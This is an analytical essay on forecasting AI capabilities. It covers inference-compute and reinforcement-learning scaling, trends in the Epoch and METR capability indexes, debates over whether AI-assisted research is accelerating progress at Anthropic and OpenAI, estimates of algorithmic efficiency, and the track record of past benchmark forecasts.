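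These rates are rough. When the two researchers repeated Jones's experiment, they found that weak players needed about 40 times more search, not 15, to replace ten times more training, and that the trade disappeared as play became perfect. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later provided a check on language models. To score 70% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, although MIRI gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times. The difference in cost would be smaller, because a model with less training compute is usually also smaller and cheaper per token.

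In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson correctly estimated the direction of the effect and gave a plausible size for it. They also singled out tasks whose answers are easy to check, and reasoning models later improved most on those tasks. But they considered only techniques added to a finished model, not training a model to make better use of the extra computation. They also couldn't estimate how much training compute chain-of-thought prompting could replace. They expected few economically important tasks to be easy to check, but software turned out to be a large exception.

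### Forecasts before September 2024

Some people expected the training step. Noam Brown had built programs that used search to play poker and the board game Diplomacy. When he joined OpenAI in July 2023, he wrote publicly that a general version of these methods could make language models far better, though each answer might cost a thousand times as much. That November, Reuters reported that some people at OpenAI saw a possible breakthrough in a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. An outsider who read both could have guessed what kind of system was coming, but not when it would arrive or how good it would be.

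Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came closest in his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to plan, search and correct its own mistakes, so that it could make good use of millions of tokens on a single task. This is a good description of o1. Toby Ord, in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes the essay as an extrapolation of pre-training, which was an important part of its argument but not all of it.

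In April 2024 Gary Marcus argued that language models were reaching a point of diminishing returns, since several companies had caught up with GPT-4 and none had clearly passed it. The evidence on pre-training, including the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss figures, supported him for a while. Ord notes that GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's training compute, had a muted launch in early 2025, and that OpenAI soon announced it would withdraw the model. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, thought that people who had said pre-training was hitting a wall were probably right, but that pessimists about AI progress as a whole had probably been wrong.

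Marcus also had to assume that no other method would take over when pre-training slowed, which means setting P(capability anyway) close to zero in the formula for combining forecasts. A forecaster in the spring of 2024 might have given larger pre-training runs only a 30% chance of producing much better mathematics, and other methods a 50% chance if those runs failed. The combined probability would have been 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, assuming that success with pre-training guaranteed the ability. Leaving out the other methods would have given 0.30. The slowdown was also temporary, since OpenAI's loss later began to fall again.

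People who expected reasoning models did not need to predict that slowdown in pre-training, because their reasons came from games, chain-of-thought prompting and measurements of inference compute. But their statements were too vague to score. A reader could not have told from any of them whether models would get 30% or 75% on AIME by the end of 2024.

### What the first reasoning models could do

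OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and previewed o3 on 20 December. DeepSeek released R1 a month later. The developers reported these results, with OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o for comparison. Codeforces is a programming competition website with a rating system like that of chess.

| Model | Announced | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12% | 808 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 74% | 1,673 |
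| o3 (preview) | December 2024 | 96.7% | 2,727 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 79.8% | 2,029 |

Performance on real software repairs improved less with R1. It solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of such repairs, which was not much better than DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little reinforcement learning on these repairs because checking them takes a long time.

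The most surprising result came from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. People find most of them easy. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. The o3 preview scored 75.7% at its lower setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public practice puzzles, though not on the ones in the test.

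ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, first put the cost at about $20 per puzzle for the lower setting, which implies more than $3,000 for the higher one. It later raised its estimates about tenfold. According to Ord, the preview generated as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve one puzzle, which a person would solve for less than $5. Villalobos and Atkinson had expected the strongest results to appear first in a version too expensive to sell widely. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 used far less computation and scored 53% at its medium setting.

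All these scores are now out of date. ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per puzzle. The revised cost estimate for o3's lower setting was nearly 400 times as high. OpenAI reported a perfect score on the 2025 edition of AIME for GPT-5.2. In February 2026, it said that SWE-bench Verified no longer usefully measured coding ability, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests rejected correct solutions.

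### Did the gains come from training or from longer answers?

If better scores come mostly from longer answers, each gain makes every use more expensive. In October 2025, Ord tried to separate the gains due to longer answers from the rest in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He used Epoch AI's data on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason for a shorter or longer time before it answers, and assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

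On each test, Ord drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths. He then compared the older model's score with the score on that line at the same length. He attributed that difference to reinforcement learning and the rest of the improvement to inference compute.

| Test | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
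|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the gain to training and half to extra inference compute. They compared the older model with the newer one running with reasoning switched off. As they noted, the newer model still wrote answers about twice as long in that mode, so some of the gain they attributed to training came from extra inference compute. Ord's procedure corrects for this.

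But his percentages also depend on which change he counts first. Ord says reinforcement learning taught the model to make productive use of chains up to 30 times as long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older model scores 40%, and would reach only 45% if made to write 30 times as much, because it would repeat itself or get lost. The newer model scores 46% at the original length and 74% at the longer one. If he counts training first, it gets 6 of the 34 points gained and length gets 28, as in the first row of the table. If he counts length first, it gets 5 points and training gets 29. Ord's data include the older model at only one length, so we can't tell from them how much it would have gained from writing more.

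His division is therefore more useful for predicting costs than for predicting abilities. An operator who wants the extra 28 points on MATH Level 5 has to pay for answers up to 30 times as long. In the interview, Ord described an AI system that could do human-level work for a dollar an hour if its abilities came from pre-training. If developers had to replace two generations of pre-training, each worth a factor of 100, with inference compute, the same work might cost $10,000 an hour. At that price, the system would at first have little effect on the economy, though people willing to pay could study it years before it became cheap. The system would also complicate rules that count only training compute.

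Falling prices weaken this argument but don't refute it. Ord himself expects prices to fall, and thinks the spread of such a system would depend more on when they fall than on when a training run ends. ARC-AGI-1 is an example of how quickly prices can fall. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents also grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so everything other than additional computing power contributed a factor of about 1.8. The date on which a forecast about a reasoning model comes true can therefore depend on the budget. For example, the forecast "AI systems will solve 85% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles" came true in December 2024 at a price of thousands of dollars per puzzle, and later at lower prices.

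Ord's analysis covers two models from one company. He thinks it is more important to find out what another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would do, but outsiders rarely have the data. A new public model usually differs from the last in its pre-training as well.

### Can developers predict the gains now?

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, carried out the first large study of this question, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on mathematics problems and regularly tested them on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. They described the results with an S-shaped curve:

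R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

For their main test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and extended it to 100,000. The later results followed the prediction closely. A larger model's results also stayed close to a curve extended from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

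Doubling the compute is a short extrapolation, though, especially near the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 0.61, the group's estimate for its best recipe in a comparison of several, and that R₀ is 0.25, C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The formula then gives 0.577 at 50,000 GPU-hours and 0.593 at 100,000. A forecaster who predicted no change would be wrong by less than two percentage points. When Khatri and colleagues repeated a run three times, their estimates of the ceiling varied by about as much.

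The curves are more useful for choosing between recipes. Some recipes that looked better early in training had lower ceilings, and the group could see this from the fitted curves before starting a long run. Small details of a recipe sometimes affected the estimated ceiling. In one early comparison, calculating the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, but the same change made little difference in the final recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model. An outsider who doesn't know such details would have trouble estimating the ceiling of a company's next model.

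Other results suggest that the ceiling is hard to find even with full information. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, point out that the curve only flattens after very long training. For the range that most runs cover, they used a simpler formula in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Meta reported a similar straight line for its model Muse Spark in April 2026 and called the gains "smooth, predictable", but the line showed success on the training problems.

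The two formulas can fit the same early results but predict different later ones. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs and compared their predictions with the results up to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The straight line was closer when the model practised only mathematics. When some programming problems were added, the straight line predicted too much and the S-curve was closer, and nobody could have told from the early fits alone which formula to trust.

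This group also tested abilities that the models had not practised, where forecasts are most needed. Predictions for mathematics held up well, but those for programming and planning were less reliable. Success in mathematics was also a poor guide to performance in other subjects. Training on the same mathematics problems moved the scores of Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma in opposite directions on many other tasks. Khatri and colleagues had seen a milder version of this problem when they trained models with small batches of questions. The models kept improving on the held-back problems, but their scores on outside tests stalled.

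A developer might instead look for the new abilities before reinforcement learning, by letting the model try each problem many times. On a planning task called BoxNet, Qwen solved 3.8% of problems in one attempt but 34% at least once in 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics, it solved 9.9% in one attempt. If reinforcement learning mostly makes rare successes common, the problems a model solves at least once in many attempts are candidates for what it will solve reliably after training.

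The list would be incomplete, because the trained model solved 51% of the BoxNet problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, so some of its successes had not shown up before. In a separate comparison on 240 questions, 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that was absent from 16 attempts by the original model. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a strategy is new, since a strategy that the original model uses 2% of the time would be absent from all 16 attempts 72% of the time. But Shen and colleagues also found that training on hard chess puzzles produced correct moves that had been almost absent before.

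They used chess because they could repeat the whole training process. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on examples of reasoning in chess moves, and finally with reinforcement learning on puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, a model's pre-training loss predicted its success on the puzzles for a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with more pre-training also improved faster. A smaller test with a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

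If this holds for large models, loss is still useful for forecasting reasoning, but only together with the compute spent on reinforcement learning. It would also help explain how OpenAI's models improved while their loss stayed flat. A forecaster would need both numbers for the next model, and companies rarely publish either.

Researchers have extrapolated reinforcement learning much further outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports reliable predictions over a hundredfold increase in compute. It used a chess-style rating in place of average reward, which rises unevenly. The published tests on language models cover two- to threefold increases. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for o3's reinforcement learning as for o1's, so even the successful extrapolations on language models would not have reached from o1 to o3.

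## Do capability trends hold when the method changes?

Broad capability trends have held through some changes of method but not others. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, the best-known index of AI capability began to grow almost twice as fast, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted only about half of the progress that followed. The faster rate then held across the industry for about two years. In 2026, data from Anthropic and OpenAI showed further changes of pace within each company, and researchers disagree about the causes.

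### Why a trend can outlast its methods

The case for extrapolation is that a general measure of capability adds up the contributions of many methods. A single method usually helps slowly at first, then quickly, then less and less. If a new method starts to help quickly as the previous one levels off, the total can keep rising steadily, and a forecaster can extend the trend without knowing what the next method will be.

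Suppose, with invented numbers, that each method eventually adds 10 points to an index. Its contribution in year t is 10/(1 + e^(−2(t − m))), where m is the year when it reaches half its gain. For methods A, B, C and D, m is 1, 3, 5 and 7.

| Year | A | B | C | D | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
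| 5 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 25.0 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 30.0 |

The index rises by 5 points every year, although no single method grows steadily. In year 4, a forecaster who had never heard of method D could still have predicted the index for year 6.

The slope of 5 points per year is each method's gain, 10 points, divided by the time between methods, two years. Either number could change. If method D added 20 points, or if new methods began arriving every year, the line would become steeper. The argument against extrapolation is that a change of method can alter the slope as well as the source of the gains.

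The trend line can also fail because no new method arrives to succeed the current one. Without method D, the index would be only 0.2 points lower in year 5 and 1.2 points lower in year 6, but 5 points lower in year 7. The index can therefore stay close to the trend line for a year or two after new methods stop arriving.

If the argument for extrapolation is right, a long trend already includes the average benefit of new methods. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds extra progress for a promising new method counts that benefit twice, unless there is reason to think the method will improve capabilities more than earlier ones did. The formula for combining forecasts can lead to the same double counting, because a value for P(capability anyway) taken from the trend already includes some of the chance that a new method works.

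### How to measure general progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from the spring of 2026. A plain average would not work, because recent models get nearly everything right on the older benchmarks and few older models have taken the newer ones. Epoch AI instead uses item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing:

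expected score = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test, and a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. σ is the S-shaped function that Ruan and colleagues used. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and models one, two and three units above it score 73%, 88% and 95%. Equal gains in ability produce smaller and smaller gains on an easy test, so the measurement depends more on harder tests as models improve. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

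The distances between models on this scale depend on the choice of S-shaped function. A different function might rank the models in much the same order but put different gaps between them, so a finding that progress has doubled depends partly on that choice.

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, uses a more concrete unit. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs AI models on the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve of this kind:

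chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the length of task that the model completes half the time. If h is two hours and β is 0.9, the model completes 87% of 15-minute tasks and 13% of 16-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 26 minutes. These values are close to the ones Bengio and colleagues gave for the best systems of 2025. The hours refer to human working time, and the model may be much faster or slower.

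### The change in 2024

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: its own index, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a fixed date, to the early data and checked their predictions against later results. It then added the next data point and repeated the process. It compared the curves mainly by their prediction error over the following six months.

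On three of the four measures, curves that allowed for acceleration predicted later results better than a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so it is unclear from the data how fast progress will be from here.

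The two-line curve also benefits from hindsight. Before September 2024, nobody outside OpenAI could have drawn a line for reasoning models, because there were none to plot. The comparison is evidence that the slope changed, but not that a forecaster could have predicted the change.

It is also hard to say how much of the acceleration reasoning training caused because, as Epoch AI notes, developers began to use more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning within the same few months. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch AI's index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, but OpenAI did not announce o1 until that September. If the April date is right, something else started the acceleration, though with so few leading models the estimate could easily be off by several months.

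WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This pattern fits the explanation that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards caused the acceleration. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a modest acceleration there could have gone unnoticed.

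The change in METR's series looks larger. METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or a factor of about 17 a year. Later estimates by other groups are closer to four months, or a factor of 8 a year.

In METR's January table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has a horizon of 320 minutes. Starting from the first model, doubling every seven months would have given 146 minutes by that November, and doubling every 89 days would have given about 500. The older, seven-month trend was far too slow for this period, but the newer one would have overshot by more than half.

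METR's measurements have become less useful just as people want to know whether progress has accelerated again. In March 2026 METR corrected an assumption in its analysis, which cut recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. That is at most a third of a doubling, so it hardly affects a trend of about eight doublings. A bigger problem is that METR lacks long tasks. It considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least that long. The tasks are also well specified, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that horizons grew much more slowly on messier real work at OpenAI.

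### Two years on the steeper line

Epoch AI's index grew by about 8 points a year before the change and about 15 points a year afterwards. Someone who extended the old trend for two years from spring 2024 would have expected 16 points of progress instead of about 30. A capability that the old trend placed in 2028 would have arrived in 2026.

Since then, extrapolation has worked well. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, thirteen months after GPT-5 scored 150. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI estimates for the period since September 2024.

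Some readers of METR's data had expected a slowdown by now. Reinforcement learning began with a small share of total compute, so developers could temporarily increase it much faster than their overall budgets. For instance, a hundred times the reinforcement learning compute DeepSeek used for R1-Zero would be almost four times the compute used for pre-training. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total compute.

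Epoch AI's index has not shown the predicted slowdown so far, though the prediction also covered 2027. One possible reason is that pre-training at OpenAI started to improve again in early 2026, just as the easy gains from reinforcement learning should have been running out. This is what one would expect if the overlapping-curves argument is right, but it is a single case, and no one is known to have forecast the timing.

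### Anthropic since October 2025

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index, which outsiders think contains more programming and agent tasks than the original. METR estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* puts the same result another way, saying that Anthropic's benchmark progress in the past year matched its progress in the two years from October 2023 to October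 2025.

That interval leaves out uncertainty about the index. When METR changed how it estimated the difficulty of the tests, the speed-up ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica reports that the speed-up was 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. The earlier rate was about 15 points a year, so the forecast for the next year could range from 17 to 44 points, depending on the assumptions.

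The result also relies on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, concedes that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same slope before and after it. Only the unreleased models rule that out. The difference matters for forecasting because a jump of 6 points still leaves the index 6 points higher after three years, while a change from 15 to 29 points a year leaves it 42 points higher.

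The trend may have both jumped and steepened. The LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. If the earlier slope was 15 points a year, the new one would be about 24 instead of 29.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objects, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), that the acceleration of 2024 was mainly OpenAI's and that Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two. If Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI, its faster progress is a delayed effect of a known method, and there is no reason to expect it to speed up again.

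This explanation fits the industry-wide index, which has not accelerated a second time, but it fits the dates less well. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the change, although its reinforcement learning may have been on a small scale then. The next year should help to decide between the explanations, because Anthropic's line should stay straight if the cause was a late start on reasoning and keep bending upwards if the cause is growing help from AI.

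### OpenAI since February 2026

OpenAI's published losses show a change in pre-training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The factor of seven is in large part due to slow progress in the earlier period. Most of the decline in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the loss then barely changed for almost three years, so a single line fits neither the drop nor the plateau well. The recent pace is unusual compared with the plateau, but less so compared with the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

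Mowshowitz raised OpenAI's change of tokenizer as a possible distortion, which would have affected the plateau. If the new tokenizer raised the loss per token by 10% and OpenAI did not correct for this, the chart would understate the reduction in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 by about 0.08, and the ratio between the two periods would be roughly three instead of seven. The tokenizer changed in 2024, so it cannot by itself explain a bend in 2026.

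The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the bend in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated ideas and used chips it already had, the loss would fall quickly for a while and then more slowly. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. It also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

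In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Reinforcement learning does not affect pre-training loss, so the bend in OpenAI's curve is not another effect of training models to reason, unless better reasoning models helped researchers improve pre-training.

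### Compute, data or AI researchers?

Larger training runs would be the simplest explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. In the spring, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gave this as one of the most likely reasons for Mythos Preview's strong results. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. But METR, which had access to the internal figures, was "confident" that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration since October 2025. Outsiders have to trust METR on this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts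 that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes would help others go faster.

METR guesses that by October 2026 AI assistance was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports this calculation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026). The group points out that a published curve supports the 1.9 figure, while there is much less public evidence for the 80%.

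Training compute is only part of what a company uses. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's guess gives too little credit to it. He uses a formula proposed by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a reason to buy more compute for their experiments. If labour and compute both grow by a factor of 1.9, progress also speeds up by 1.9, but the additional labour alone would have given only 1.9^0.55, or 1.42. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. Part of the disagreement is about how much to credit to AI, since the company might not have bought the extra compute if AI had not made it worthwhile. The distinction matters for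 a forecast if chips become scarce, because progress would then slow even as AI researchers improved.

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. By the same formula, with research compute unchanged, that would speed up progress by a factor of 12^0.55, or 3.9, which is twice the speedup METR measured. The employees may be overestimating, the benefits may not yet have reached finished models, or some work may not speed up in proportion.

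Data could also explain part of the gains. Developers have paid experts to write solutions and build practice tasks in programming and mathematics, which count heavily in the indexes. Such data can produce a large improvement once, but another such improvement would require a new subject or much better material.

These explanations lead to different forecasts even when they fit the past equally well.

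| Explanation | What it implies for the trend |
|---|---|
| Unusually large training runs | Slower progress once compute cannot grow as fast |
| More compute for experiments | Continued fast progress while research budgets keep growing |
| Better data for programming and mathematics | A lasting gain in those subjects, less elsewhere |
| Delayed research applied all at once | A burst, then a return to a slower pace |
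| A late start on reinforcement learning | A straight line at the new slope |
| AI that speeds up research | A slope that keeps increasing, unless compute or another input limits it |
| Changes in the index or the tokenizer | Some or all of the apparent speed-up is not real |

Pachocki expects AI's contribution to grow, and thinks AI could produce a burst of fundamental advances in pre-training as early as 2027, like the recent one in mathematics. He bases this on an analogy with mathematics, but acknowledges that research on training relies more on experiments, which take compute and time.

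### Why algorithmic efficiency is a poor guide to the next method

Forecasters cannot predict the effect of new methods from published estimates of algorithmic efficiency, the reduction over time in the compute needed for a given level of performance. The estimates differ too much, largely because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given loss on text fell by a factor of about 3 a year from 2012 to 2023. Their estimate covers only pre-training.

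By one calculation, the training compute needed to reach a fixed score on a benchmark index fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year among models released between 2023 and 2025. The calculation uses the smallest training run that had reached the score by each date, so it includes gains from post-training and from training small models on the answers of larger ones that already have the ability. Reasoning models make the trend look steeper still, because they achieve part of their score with inference compute, which the calculation leaves out.

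The range of 16 to 60 comes from averaging very uneven results in two ways. The yearly factor was about 2 for one score and about 30,000 for another. Leaving out Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which had used unusually large amounts of compute, reduced the upper figure to 44.

Over two years, a factor of 3 a year compounds to 9, while a factor of 60 compounds to 3,600. The larger factor measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing ability falls, so it is useful for forecasting how soon an ability will spread but much less useful for forecasting new ones. A forecaster who multiplied it by the growth in training compute would overestimate progress at the frontier.

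Efficiency gains also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models to see how much each had contributed. These experiments, together with published estimates for other improvements, explained less than a 100-fold gain. They then compared models of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, grew with compute. With this effect included, they could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

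On this account, the long-run rate comes mostly from one change of architecture combined with much larger training runs, so it would be misleading to treat it as a steady rate of improvement that will continue at 3 times a year. A researcher who had tested the transformer only on small models would also have greatly underestimated its value at large scale.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the size of the effect with an invented example. Suppose a new design cuts the compute needed for a training run by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Its advantage then grows by about 30% for every tenfold increase in compute. If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, the measured gain rises by 17% to 20% a year even if nobody invents anything new. Davidson thinks this adds little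 to companies' own estimates of their progress, because they probably measure it every few months, and scale changes little in that time. The problem is greater for historical averages and for small tests of an untried method.

Even a perfect estimate of efficiency wouldn't show what the next method will be able to do, because it only measures how much compute is needed to reach a fixed level of ability. An estimate based on loss also leaves out the gains from training models to reason, the method behind the largest change in capability trends since 2023.

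## How accurate have forecasts of AI capabilities been?

Since 2021, people who forecast AI benchmark scores have mostly guessed too low, and their largest misses came when a new method arrived between the forecast and the outcome. Forecasts about AI's effects outside benchmarks have been wrong in both directions. Forecasts of how capable AI systems will be by a certain date need to be scored separately from forecasts of which methods will get them there. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, for example, correctly predicted when a computer would become champion at Go but was wrong about the method.

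### The MATH contest of 2021

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from high school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on it. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 forecast surprisingly high.

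At the end of June 2022, Google's model Minerva scored 50.3%, reaching the level expected for 2025 three years early. Google had trained PaLM further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, had it write out its steps, and taken the most common of many answers. With only one answer per problem, Minerva scored 33.6%, still far above the forecast for 2022. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps, was not yet public when the forecasters gave their estimates. In the same contest, the forecasters overestimated how quickly models would improve at recognising images that someone had altered to fool them.

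### Experts, superforecasters and newsletter readers

In a larger test that began in 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics in a tournament. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

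| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' probabilities for these four results add up to 0.39, so they expected fewer than one to occur, and the experts expected about one. All four occurred. Anyone who failed to foresee reasoning models would probably have been wrong about several of these results, so the four mistakes are not independent.

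Over all 38 questions with known outcomes, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither individual forecasters nor the groups' median forecasts beat a rule that extended the current trend. The institute says such rules did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. The forecasters also greatly overestimated progress in green technology, so they did not generally underestimate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts.

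Forecasters did much better in a survey about AI progress in 2025, which 421 people answered around the start of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the outcomes.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when forecasters answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
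| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard problems with checkable answers) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

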